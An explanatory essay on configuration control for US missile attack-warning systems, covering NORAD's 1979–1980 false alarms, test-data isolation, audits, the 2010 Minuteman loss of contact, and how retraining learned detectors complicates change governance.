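# Configuration control and change governance for attack-warning software and learned detectors

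## How attack warning works and what counts as a change to it

A missile attack warning system is the network of sensors, computers and command posts through which a government learns that missiles are heading for its territory. The United States designed its first radars for this purpose in the mid-1950s, and engineers have been altering the system ever since because satellites wear out, other countries test new missiles and programmers find faults. The system has to keep operating while they work on it. A mistake in that work can cause a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no attack, or a missed detection, which is a launch that produces no warning.

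Configuration control means changing a system only through recorded, reviewed and approved steps. Engineers developed it for hardware and hand-written code. It is harder to apply to detectors that learn their rules from example data. The US armed forces now want such detectors for missile tracking and, in some proposals, for missile warning.

### From launch to conference

In 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee sent two of its members to find out why the US attack-warning system had raised false alarms that June. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), is an unusually plain public account of the system and describes how a warning passes from the sensor to the president.

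Infrared satellites give the first sign of a launch by detecting the heat of the burning motor shortly after it ignites. The system compares the pattern of that heat, its signature, with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Radars come next. In 1980, Pave Paws radars watched for missiles from submarines and should have detected them within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, an older set of radars, would have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and one more radar would have detected them near the end of their flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine's missile can take less, and could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so officers might have the whole system available for only a short part of an attack.

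Four command posts received the data: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which kept bombers on alert; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD's computers also analyzed these data and sent the results to the other three, which could then compare two separate computations of a submarine attack and notice if a software error at NORAD had made them differ. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, so the other posts saw only NORAD's results and had no second computation to check them against.

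When the data showed a threat or were ambiguous, the posts conferred by a fixed procedure. A missile display conference brought in the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat to North America existed. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to help forces survive. When the senators wrote, nobody had yet convened a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

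Officers also routinely held display conferences whenever someone moved or reconfigured a sensor, because the change might produce unusual data. People who worked with the system every day already saw changes to it as a likely source of such data.

Much of the equipment is no longer in use. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, the infrared type on watch in 1980, in September 2026. The principle of cross-checking remains. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists corroboration by independent sensors as a requirement for the president's decision.

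### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The military calls this cross-check dual phenomenology. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects solid objects, so they make different mistakes. Forest fires and volcanoes show up in infrared, but they give a radar no moving object to track. A dead rocket body falling out of orbit can fool a radar, as one did in October 1979, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

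Invented figures can show how requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, on any given night, of reporting a launch that never happened. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so on the same night is the product of the two, or one in a million. But requiring agreement also means more missed detections and a longer wait. If each sensor detects 99 of every 100 real missiles, officers who insist on reports from both will catch about 98, and they will have to wait for the slower sensor. This is why a report from one sensor is enough to start a conference, and the second sensor is used to confirm or dismiss that report.

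Multiplying the two sensors' error probabilities is valid only while their errors are independent, and they stop being independent once the two data streams merge. From there the streams share processors, software and message circuits, so one fault can create false reports from both sensors or suppress real ones. The false alarms of June 1980 began in one of these shared components, a communications processor at NORAD. Controllers dismissed them partly because the displays fed directly by the sensors showed nothing. Most changes subject to configuration control affect these shared components, where agreement between sensors gives the least protection.

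### The parts that can change

Alarm logic is everything that decides whether sensor data become a warning. It has five kinds of part.

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Signature template | Stores the heat pattern of a known missile for comparison with new readings | Adding the pattern of a new missile after its first test flight |
| Detection threshold | Sets the level of evidence at which the system raises an alarm | Lowering the brightness at which a hot spot counts as a possible launch |
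| Correlation rule | Determines how reports from different sources combine | Requiring a match between two sources before bomber crews go on alert |
| Message format | Fixes which fields a message has and what they mean | Removing the missile count from a routine test message |
| Learned model | Turns sensor data into a score by rules fitted to examples | Fitting the model again with another year of recordings |

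NORAD used to check its circuits to the other command posts by constantly sending them a filler message. This message had the same format as an attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD then switched to a filler message that reports only the state of the circuits. This change didn't alter any sensor or threshold, but it removed one way a hardware fault could cause a false attack warning.

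Alarm logic can include instructions on a checklist as well as code. A person carried out the correlation rule, for example. Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker force upon any indication of attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD.

Some of the logic in an attack-warning system is stored as data, so it can change while the code stays the same. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* quotes a Missile Defense Agency notice to industry about plans for the early-warning radar software that sorts the objects in a missile's path. The agency wants the next version to keep its classification database in a plain file, so that staff can reconfigure it for a new threat without recompiling the program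 or going back to the developer. Reviewers who checked only the code would miss any resulting change in how the radar classifies objects.

The definition excludes hardware, but new hardware can still affect how the logic behaves. Newell, in *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed*, describes new processing computers for the five Upgraded Early Warning Radars, whose primary mission is missile warning and missile defense. The same program may run at a different speed or round numbers differently on a new computer, and either difference can change the result in a borderline case.

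Whole processing systems change as well. On September 23, 2025, Space Operations Command accepted new software into live missile warning in Colorado. The software processes infrared satellite data and is part of a program called FORGE. Operational acceptance means official approval for real-world use, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm. FORGE's sources included the old Defense Support Program satellites. An official on the program said it had to take in their data for as long as they sent any, because switching off a sensor degrades current operations. A year later those satellites were gone and the software had lost an input, which counts as a change to a warning system even if its code stays the same.

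### Keeping track of changes

The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), a non-binding handbook, divides configuration management into four main activities. It uses "configuration control" only for the second, but people also commonly use the term more loosely for all four.

The first step is identification, in which engineers decide which parts to track separately, give each a name and version number, and document how it connects to its neighbors. The approved versions together form the baseline, a recorded state that engineers compare every later change against. If they don't list the threshold table as a separate part, they may miss changes to it.

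The next step is control. Anyone who wants to alter the threshold writes a proposal, and a change board, the group with authority over the baseline, approves, rejects or defers it. People have long been tempted to bypass the board. In 1980, programmers could alter a running system with octal patches, corrections entered directly as machine code in base-eight numbers. An outside firm that audited NORAD's software that year reported, as a preliminary finding, that such patches were few and very tightly controlled.

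Status accounting records which proposals the board has approved, which sites have installed them, and which sites still run the older version. An audit then checks those records against the machine. The handbook distinguishes a functional audit, which checks whether a part performs as its specification requires, from a physical audit, which checks whether the part matches its own documents. After June 1980 the Air Force Communications Command checked more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires in NORAD's warning computers. Hart and Goldwater recorded that it corrected errors in both the wiring and the documentation.

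### Detectors that learn from data

A learned detector uses rules fitted to example data rather than written by hand. In simplified form, it takes a sensor reading x and computes a score s = f(x, θ), where θ is a long list of numbers, often millions of them. Its makers collect past readings and label each one "launch" or "no launch". A training program then adjusts θ in small steps so that, on average, the scores move closer to the labels. In use, the detector raises an alarm when s reaches a threshold τ.

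Missile warning was already using recorded data by the 1970s, when the Defense Support Program had automated recognition of infrared signatures. Hays calls this a precursor to pattern-recognition techniques. An engineer can remove a stored signature and know roughly what will follow, because it belongs to an identifiable missile, whereas the individual numbers in θ seldom correspond to anything so specific.

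The effects of retraining a detector, which means fitting it again on new or changed data, are therefore harder to predict than those of editing a rule. If an engineer lowers the alarm threshold τ from 0.80 to 0.75, every event with a score between those values becomes an alarm and no existing alarm disappears. The engineer can list the affected recordings before anyone installs the change. Retraining replaces the learned parameters θ, which can raise the scores of some events and lower those of others, including kinds of event that were not in the new data. Engineers can find out which scores change only by running the new version on those events. The change board may receive a one-line proposal in either case, such as "lower the threshold" or "add this year's launches", but the second describes only the new training data and gives little indication of how the detector's behavior will change.

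Retraining also adds to the list of things to identify and record. The new version depends on the whole training pipeline: the data, the labels, the training code, and the people and machines that produce and deliver it. A mislabeled recording in the training archive is a fault in the detector, even though the radars never use that archive.

Whether a model is frozen or learns in service matters more than which algorithm it uses. A frozen model keeps the same parameters θ until its makers release a new version, so testers can examine it, a board can approve it, and an auditor can confirm months later that the site still runs the approved parameters. A model that learns in service keeps adjusting θ as data arrive, so by evening it is no longer the version that passed its tests that morning. It has no fixed baseline, and each adjustment is a change that no board has seen. Live data are also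 poor training material for attack warning because they contain fires, test flights, space launches and faults but rarely, if ever, an attack. A detector that learns from them gets constant practice at dismissing events and almost none at recognizing an attack.

Engineers can retrain a model regularly without letting it learn in service. For example, they can retrain it offline every month, test the result, and release it frozen.

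### What is public about machine learning in missile warning

The nearest thing to a fielded example is Advanced Object Classification, radar software that the Missile Defense Agency sought to upgrade in October 2025. Version 1.0 already runs on the Upgraded Early Warning Radars. The agency's overview of the program mentions 37 algorithms and the use of machine learning, without specifically linking machine learning to version 1.0. The software classifies objects in the middle of a missile's flight, when decoys and other countermeasures may accompany the warhead, so that defenders can aim interceptors. By then the attack warning has normally gone out. So a learned component probably runs on radars that also serve attack warning, but it is used to classify objects rather than to decide whether an attack has begun.

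The rest of the record consists of experiments and intentions. Hays describes AI as "being explored" for combining data from several sensors and for telling real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight, and mentions that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using it to pick out missile trajectories against cluttered backgrounds. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* describes a tool that would immediately tell a missile warning unit what type of missile it is tracking, but only as an example of what the Space Force could build. Space Systems Command has also said that space-based tracking and interceptors for the planned Golden Dome missile shield "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". This is a goal, and the space-based interceptors are due to demonstrate a capability by 2028.

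The most direct proposal came in September 2026, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would fuse radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into alerts about space and missile threats, each with a confidence score (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or into an automated workflow. Bidders had to show that their tools detect events faster and more accurately than existing systems do. Offers were due on September 24, and the request is not evidence that any warning center uses such software.

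Systems that keep learning while in service are rarer still. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* lists "continuous-learning capabilities" as an aim for the company's Next Generation Interceptor, which would refine its guidance from flight and sensor data. But the interceptor is a weapon for shooting down missiles, and the learning would affect its steering, whereas learning in a warning system would affect judgment. Much of the relevant work is presumably secret, so the thin public record is only weak evidence that warning centers don't use learned models.

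The record is clearer on policy. According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. The head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that people would remain part of every step essential to advising the president on the use of nuclear weapons or carrying out the president's orders. Warning surely informs such decisions. But the officer in the loop works with the output of whatever version is running, and normally has had no part in choosing it.

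## Keeping test data out of the live system

Developers have to test new warning software against an attack before it can go into service. They have no recordings of a real attack, so they simulate one, and a good simulation produces the same messages that real missiles would. If those messages reach the live side of the system, officers see an attack on their screens. This happened at NORAD on November 9, 1979, and twice more in March 1980. A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980, but NORAD triggered the last of them by searching for the fault on live circuits.

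### The test of November 9, 1979

That day the displays in Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. As designed, the computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off without the president.

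The attack was a simulation. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers, NORAD was using the simulation to test software for 427M, its new computer system, and the simulated data somehow moved into the regular warning display. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a report that Odom forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data.

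The better-known account, which newspapers took from Pentagon briefings, is that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats it, as does Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, where a technician inserts the tape. UPI (2019) called the source a missile launch drill. The State Department gave NATO allies a more accurate account that same November, telling them that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake. The tape belonged in the test, but part of its contents went where it shouldn't have. Better labels and training might stop people from loading the wrong tape, but they won't help if data from the right tape can reach the live displays by a route that nobody has found.

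Nobody found out how the test data reached the live system. NORAD set up a review board, modeled on the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, and it ran tests until February 14, 1980. NORAD's commander then told the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not replicate "the precise mode of failure" of a device called the Message Generator Recorder (Hartinger, 1980). The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

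In a later article from an Air Force public affairs office, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, Smith offers a simpler explanation, which is that testers meant to use an off-line backup system but ran the scenario on the operational one. This may be true, but Smith also writes that command centers notified the president and that Soviet forces raised their own readiness in response. Papers in the National Security Archive show that the warning call went no further than the national security adviser, and they don't support the claim about Soviet forces, so Hartinger's open verdict on the cause is safer.

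### Why NORAD tested on the operational system

427M was used to watch for missiles while it was still unfinished and programmers were still changing it. It had come on line in 1979, but a 1981 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, put its official initial operating date at November 1981, five years late. The auditors blamed divided management and standard-issue computers that did not suit the job. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions.

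Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD after the November alarm and asked why it had allowed development testing on 427M. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the answer, officers had recognized the danger and requested an "isolated" auxiliary computer for tests, but the request failed for "lack of funds".

The first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. In the report that Odom forwarded, Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". But the rule still permitted the connection. It also took effect before the review board had finished looking for the fault, so Brown could not have known whether it would prevent the same failure during a properly announced test.

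### Two more leaks in March 1980

The next two leaks happened during announced, supervised tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two accounts of them, both dated March 7.

On March 5, engineers were checking the new Pave Paws West radar, which was not yet in service, while a NORAD general monitored the test. Two simulations went well. A third tape started at 19:44 Greenwich time. The radar's computer identified one of the simulated targets as real and reported it to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference a minute later.

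The precautions were much more elaborate the next day, when NORAD tested 427M with an infrared satellite, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Organizers had briefed the participants and given 72 hours' notice. Staff had switched on test override lights in NORAD's command center and opened a voice line to all users, and a general was again monitoring. Two hours into the test, staff in the United States told the satellite's ground station in Australia to throw a switch. The switch was set to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. NORAD held another display conference four minutes later.

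The two accounts disagree about who caused the switch error. The draft prepared for the Joint Chiefs blames the operator in Australia for putting the switch in the wrong position. William Perry, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, blamed an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, for giving the wrong order. The remedy would be better training in Australia if the draft is right, or a better script in Colorado if Perry is. Neither account addresses why a single switch could turn test data into live data.

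Perry reported as "good news" that the new test procedures "preclude any false alert". He must have meant an alert of forces, because false data had just reached NORAD on two successive days. In the machine-read transcript of the memo, he then says he is convinced that "we have done everything that can be done" to keep test data from going out as real. The scan may have dropped a "not", since the sentence begins with "However" and in the next one Perry sends an assistant secretary to NORAD to recommend further corrections. Either way, he knew that the existing measures had let test data through.

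They did limit the harm. Everyone was on the line and expecting a test, so staff recognized both errors immediately and no forces reacted. But officers who have been told to expect six hours of simulated missiles are more likely to dismiss a real one.

The March leaks also differed from the November one in where the false data entered. In November the simulation appeared in NORAD's computers, so checking the sensors exposed it. In March the false data came from a radar and a satellite station, where officers would look for confirmation, so only data from a different type of sensor could have contradicted it.

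Hartinger's letter on the November alarm went out on March 14, eight days after the second leak. He wrote that "stringent safeguards" now ruled out a repetition. He also listed a test facility separate from Cheyenne Mountain among the major actions still to come.

### The alarms of June 1980

In June NORAD's main computer analyzed the sensor data correctly. A communications multiplexer then formatted the results as messages and sent them to the other command posts, along with the filler messages. Richard DeLauer, Perry's successor, described the fault in testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981). A chip on a circuit board between the multiplexer's small computer and the outgoing line intermittently wrote 2s in place of 0s. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ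 by one bit, so a one-bit error can turn one into the other.

The filler had the same format as an attack message, so each stray 2 appeared as a report of an attack. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, so the officers responsible for judging the warning could not see what the other posts' screens showed.

The first sign of trouble came on May 28, 1980, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began to investigate. Brown reported this and the later alarms to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's staff told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but they had kept no records before June 1980 and so had little to compare the event with.

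At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it quickly reached 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

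All the posts soon concluded that the data were false. The sensors detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each post saw different ones. The last two clues were luck. If the faulty chip had sent the same believable number to every post, officers would have had only the sensors to rely on. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference triggered the launch of Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

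NORAD now had an intermittent fault. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), NORAD staff analyzed the recordings, installed a "software trap" (a program meant to recognize the error if it returned), and put the computers back in the June 3 configuration. They wanted the error to recur so that they could trace it.

The error came back on June 6 at 3:38 p.m. The trap didn't identify it in time, and Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, describes the data as almost identical to those of June 3. Nobody called a threat assessment conference this time, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

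The June 6 alarm occurred while engineers were trying to provoke a known fault in equipment that still fed the screens on which Strategic Air Command acted. The GAO lists it as having occurred "during operational testing". Brown told Carter that the June alarms, unlike the one in November, could not be traced to improper test procedures, which is fair for the June 3 alarm but not for this one. After June 6, NORAD moved live warning to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It could have done so on June 4 and then studied the faulty channel with its output disconnected. The backup lacked some of the displays that NORAD used for detailed attack assessment, but NORAD relied on it until Brown approved 427M's return to normal operation on November 6.

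The chip is the probable but unproven cause. An analysis by Ford Aerospace, a contractor, identified it as the cause, and a task force of outside experts considered this highly probable. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

### What NORAD repaired

Replacing the chip would have dealt with only one component, and DeLauer explained that the Pentagon also wanted to catch any similar failure in future, whichever part caused it. That was sensible because nobody could reproduce the fault. Hart and Goldwater and the GAO describe the main repairs, each of which addresses a different weakness.

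| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| A message could change while the equipment prepared it for sending | Programs that trace each message through preparation and compare the result with the input |
| The receiving post could not recognize a corrupted message | Error-checking codes on messages |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts | A display of outgoing data, and monitors that sound an alarm when a warning message leaves |
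| The filler had the same format as an attack message | A filler that reports only the state of the circuits |
| Engineers tested software on the operational computers | An off-site test facility |

The error-checking codes included a cyclic redundancy check. In a simplified version with ordinary numbers, the sender and receiver use the same divisor, say 7. The sender divides the message by 7 and attaches the remainder. For a message of 000, the remainder is 0. If a transmission fault changes 000 to 200, the receiver divides 200 by 7, gets a remainder of 4 instead of the attached 0, and rejects the message. Real checks use binary arithmetic and longer remainders, so very few errors go undetected.

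The sender has to calculate the remainder before the message passes through any part that might fail. If NORAD's equipment had calculated it after the faulty chip, it would have attached a correct remainder to a false number. Such a code also cannot stop test data from leaking into the live system, because a simulated attack message is not corrupted and so passes the check with a valid remainder.

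The new filler was the most thorough of the message repairs. The other measures detect an error after it has occurred, but the new filler has no place where a stray 2 could indicate an attack. It also made the new alarm on outgoing messages useful, because any message in the attack format became a reason to look. When every filler looked like an attack message, the alarm would have had to inspect the numbers to tell them apart. According to the GAO, NORAD's commander also took over the release of all outgoing warning messages. That puts a person between a faulty computer and the other posts, but it adds a step in a real attack.

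The off-site test facility was the isolated computer that NORAD had asked for before November 1979. It stood in Colorado Springs, had no physical or electrical connection to the computers in Cheyenne Mountain, and did the same work as 427M. It cost $16 million. NORAD leased the computers from Honeywell and bought some other equipment from Ford Aerospace. Hart and Goldwater recorded that approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months. The facility began operating on September 29, 1980, and NORAD planned to have it fully operational by March 1981. Engineers could deliberately overload software there to see when it failed, which would have been reckless on the live system. The GAO concluded that alarms like the one in November 1979 should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested on the live 427M.

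### Tests that need the real network

Testing on a separate copy of the computers suits software development better than exercises. Engineers can't use a copy of NORAD's computers in Colorado Springs to check whether a ground station in Australia is correctly connected, and it doesn't let officers at four command posts practice working together. Both March leaks of test data came from tests that involved sensors outside Cheyenne Mountain. Such tests and exercises have to send simulated data over real equipment, so they need another way to keep it separate from live data.

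The Air Force had a detailed design for separating exercise data from live data twelve years before the November alarm. *Operational Specification for Exercise and Evaluation Capability* (Elias, 1967) described it for 473L, a command and control system at Air Force headquarters that was separate from NORAD's warning system. Before an exercise, operators would copy every file that the exercise might alter. Exercise messages could then change only the exercise copy, and live messages only the live one. If a file had no copy, the computer would reject the change. Exercise reports would carry the letters EX in their headers, and every exercise display and printed page would carry the word EXERCISE at top and bottom. Each new message would start a new page so that live and exercise messages never shared one.

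Elias treated incoming messages as live unless they were labeled as exercise data. An attack-warning system has to do the same, because the opposite rule would let officers ignore a real attack whose messages lacked a label. Under this rule, however, a test message that loses its label looks like an attack. Labels therefore reduce false alarms only as far as every machine that handles the messages preserves them. 473L would have run both test and live data on one computer. On March 5, 1980, the radar's own software lost the distinction between test and live data.

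NORAD also made a permanent group responsible for keeping test data out of the live system. Smith describes this group, the Test Control Flight, which began in 1980 and had 18 members when the article appeared. About 150 times a year, it reconfigures warning systems so that radars and operations centers can safely take part in a test or exercise, but it does no testing itself. At least six members work on each event, and the flight keeps all participants on a voice conference throughout.

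Smith reports that no test or exercise under the group's control has led to an incident. If true, that is a good record over thousands of reconfigurations. But the evidence is weak, because it is the group's own account, told by a public affairs writer whose history of 1979 is unreliable, and a leak of test data that staff caught within a minute might never have become public. False events of some kind continued, according to GAO testimony in September 1985, which blamed the earlier problems on a bad chip and "lax test procedures".

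### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer of a proposed test should first ask for a drawing of every connection between the test equipment and the live displays. Live data may flow to a test computer, since engineers often need them there, but nothing should be able to flow back. A connection that can physically carry data in only one direction is better than a switch, and a switch is better than a rule about who may use the connection. If the test needs a switch, the reviewer should find out what happens when someone sets it wrongly. When this happened in March 1980, test data went out as real. Fault-finding needs the same scrutiny as tests of new software, and engineers should move live warning to other equipment before they try to reproduce a fault.

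If simulated data must pass through live equipment, each message needs its own mark identifying it as simulated. The reviewer should follow that mark from the simulation tape to the last screen, through every program that combines, reformats or stores the data, and ask for a trial in which someone deliberately removes the mark to see whether anything else would stop the message. The marks should also stay on the recordings, because engineers may later train a detector on them, and an unmarked simulation would enter the training data as a real event.

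Routine messages such as fillers, line tests and status reports need a separate check because they go out all day, so even a rare fault will eventually alter one. Engineers can change each character in turn and see whether any altered message reads as an attack. NORAD's old filler would have failed this test, because changing a missile count would have made it read as an attack.

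## Recording exactly what is installed

A drawing of every connection helps a reviewer only if it matches the equipment. Every proposed change, such as replacing a circuit board, moving a wire or lowering a threshold, starts from an existing configuration. The members of a change board can't inspect every rack, so they rely on documents to know what that configuration is. If someone has altered the equipment without updating the documents, the board approves a change to a configuration that no longer exists. The tests supporting the proposal may be misleading too, because engineers built the test copy from the same documents.

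### The audits after June 1980

After the false alarms of June 1980, the Air Force checked what NORAD's warning computers contained. Hart and Goldwater report that Honeywell audited all of its equipment in 427M to verify that each item had the correct configuration, and that the Air Force Communications Command's wire audit found errors in both the wiring and the documents.

Those two kinds of error need opposite repairs. Suppose a wire runs to terminal 12 and the drawing shows terminal 14. If the drawing is right, someone should move the wire. If a technician moved the wire years ago to make the circuit work and never updated the drawing, someone should correct the drawing, because moving the wire back would break the circuit. An auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone which has happened. The auditor needs the history of changes, or has to work out from the circuit's purpose where the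 wire belongs.

Hart and Goldwater gave no count of the errors and didn't connect any of them to the June alarms. A wire audit also wouldn't have exposed the suspected chip, which could be the right type in the right place and still fail occasionally. The audits are better evidence of how much equipment can differ from its documents while a system appears to work.

Both auditors were also checking equipment they had supplied or looked after. Honeywell had made the machines, and the Communications Command was by then responsible for maintaining the warning system's communications and electronics. Teledyne Brown Engineering, the outside firm that found few octal patches, was auditing the connections between software modules. Its other preliminary findings were that testers could trace requirements through to test plans and reports, and that new versions were small enough to manage. The software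 records may have been in better order than the wiring records, though nobody examined both in the same way.

An audit also starts going out of date as soon as it ends. Another contractor's study of the communications equipment led to rewired power distribution and new settings for automatic measurements, and NORAD planned to replace its message processors by June 1981. Each of these changes needed new drawings.

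### The loss of contact on October 23, 2010

Thirty years later, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The fault was in the control and monitoring of the missiles. It was not a false attack warning, since no sensor reported a launch. Investigators traced the fault to a replacement part, and the Air Force had seen much the same fault twelve years earlier.

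A Minuteman squadron has 50 silos and five underground launch control centers. Two officers staff each center in 24-hour shifts and normally look after ten missiles. Buried cables join all the centers and silos. According to Adkins's *ICBM Command and Control*, an Air Force officer's account of the network, any center can monitor or command any silo in its squadron, and every point on the network repeats the commands it receives. This lets commands reach a silo by another route if someone cuts a cable. The network dates from the early 1960s and carried only about 1,300 bits per second.

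The centers take turns on these shared lines. In its time slot, a center queries a missile, and the missile's equipment replies with its status. If a second center transmits during that slot, the signals overlap and the receivers can't decode either one. Relaying messages from point to point helps when a cable breaks, but it probably makes this fault worse by spreading the stray transmission through the squadron.

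One center "didn't wait to take its turn" to transmit that night, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, a spokesman for Air Force Global Strike Command, said in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (2010). He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the result was like 50 people trying to speak at once on one walkie-talkie frequency.

*Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020) reports that the crews' screens showed every missile only as "down". According to an early press account relayed in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), this status also took the silos' intrusion and warhead separation alarms offline. The officers could not tell a healthy missile from one being tampered with, and they could not have sent a command to stop an unauthorized launch. Shortly before 2 a.m., a lieutenant called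 a support center and admitted to having "no idea what's happening right now", according to Air Force records used for VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*.

Crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose the problem and isolate the faulty center. They switched control of all 50 missiles to a single center and soon had every center back on the network except one, which the Air Force kept offline for study. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, the head of Global Strike Command, gave the time as 46 minutes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* and said that normal monitoring returned once crews could shut down the faulty center. Security forces surveyed all 50 sites with cameras, but inspecting them in person took several hours.

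### How the official explanation developed

The first press reports blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied. By October 27 a Pentagon spokesman was telling the Associated Press (2010) that a computer component had probably failed. Thomas was less certain that day, saying in a report carried by the *Taipei Times* that "it could be the part, it could be the way that it was installed", or it could be the way other equipment had queried it. The cause mattered because a bad part needs replacing, a bad installation needs a new procedure, and a bad query may need new software. Teams from Wyoming and from Hill Air Force Base in Utah tried to reproduce the fault, and the Air Force gave crews interim procedures to deal with it faster if it recurred. General Carrol Chandler, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, called it "a fairly difficult problem to troubleshoot and solve", as Scully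 reported for *National Journal*.

In a report completed on November 15, investigators found that a replacement circuit card in one center's computer was not fully seated in its slot. Burns (2013), in *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, puts the gap at an eighth of an inch. VICE News puts it at a sixteenth and adds that a maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours before the missiles went offline. Either the worker had not pushed it in properly or low-level vibration had loosened it afterwards. Borja's 2020 account still relies on the November report, so the loose card remains the best public explanation.

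The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar." On June 5, 1998, the Air Force briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron while workers were installing new cards in a missile base computer. It happened again on August 28. These are probably the late-1990s failures at Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota that Thomas mentioned within days of the Wyoming incident. A 1998 report traced similar trouble to a different loose card in the same type of computer. The report recommended a new installation procedure and a study of possible hardware changes.

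The Air Force never carried out some of the 1998 recommendations, including one to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, to reveal any card sticking up above the others. The 2010 investigators thought that this check "may have prevented the situation completely". In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on updated software, equipment to detect jamming of the line, and hardware to check that cards were fully seated and keep them that way.

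### Reassurance and criticism

Officials stressed that the Air Force had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that the crews could not have fired them on the president's orders. Both statements can be true, because the underground crews had lost control but an airborne launch center could still have sent the command by radio.

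That backup radio path, which preserved the president's ability to launch, was also open to anyone who could forge the aircraft's command. Ground centers normally keep sending a signal that blocks launch commands from the aircraft, Borja explains, but they could not send it during the failure. Forging the command would have been very hard, since a launch requires several unique codes, but the crews had no way to restore the missing layer of protection until they had found the fault.

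An Air Force spokesman said that crews could still monitor the missiles' security. But John Noonan, who had served on launch crews at the same base, told a panel that there was "no security situational awareness" around the missiles for 45 minutes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The spokesman's statement is accurate if cameras and patrols count as monitoring, but if the silo alarms were offline, Noonan's description is closer to what the crews could see from their consoles.

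Noonan had lost contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times in 300 shifts. At that rate, 50 unrelated failures in the same minute are practically impossible, so the crews had good reason to suspect something all the missiles shared.

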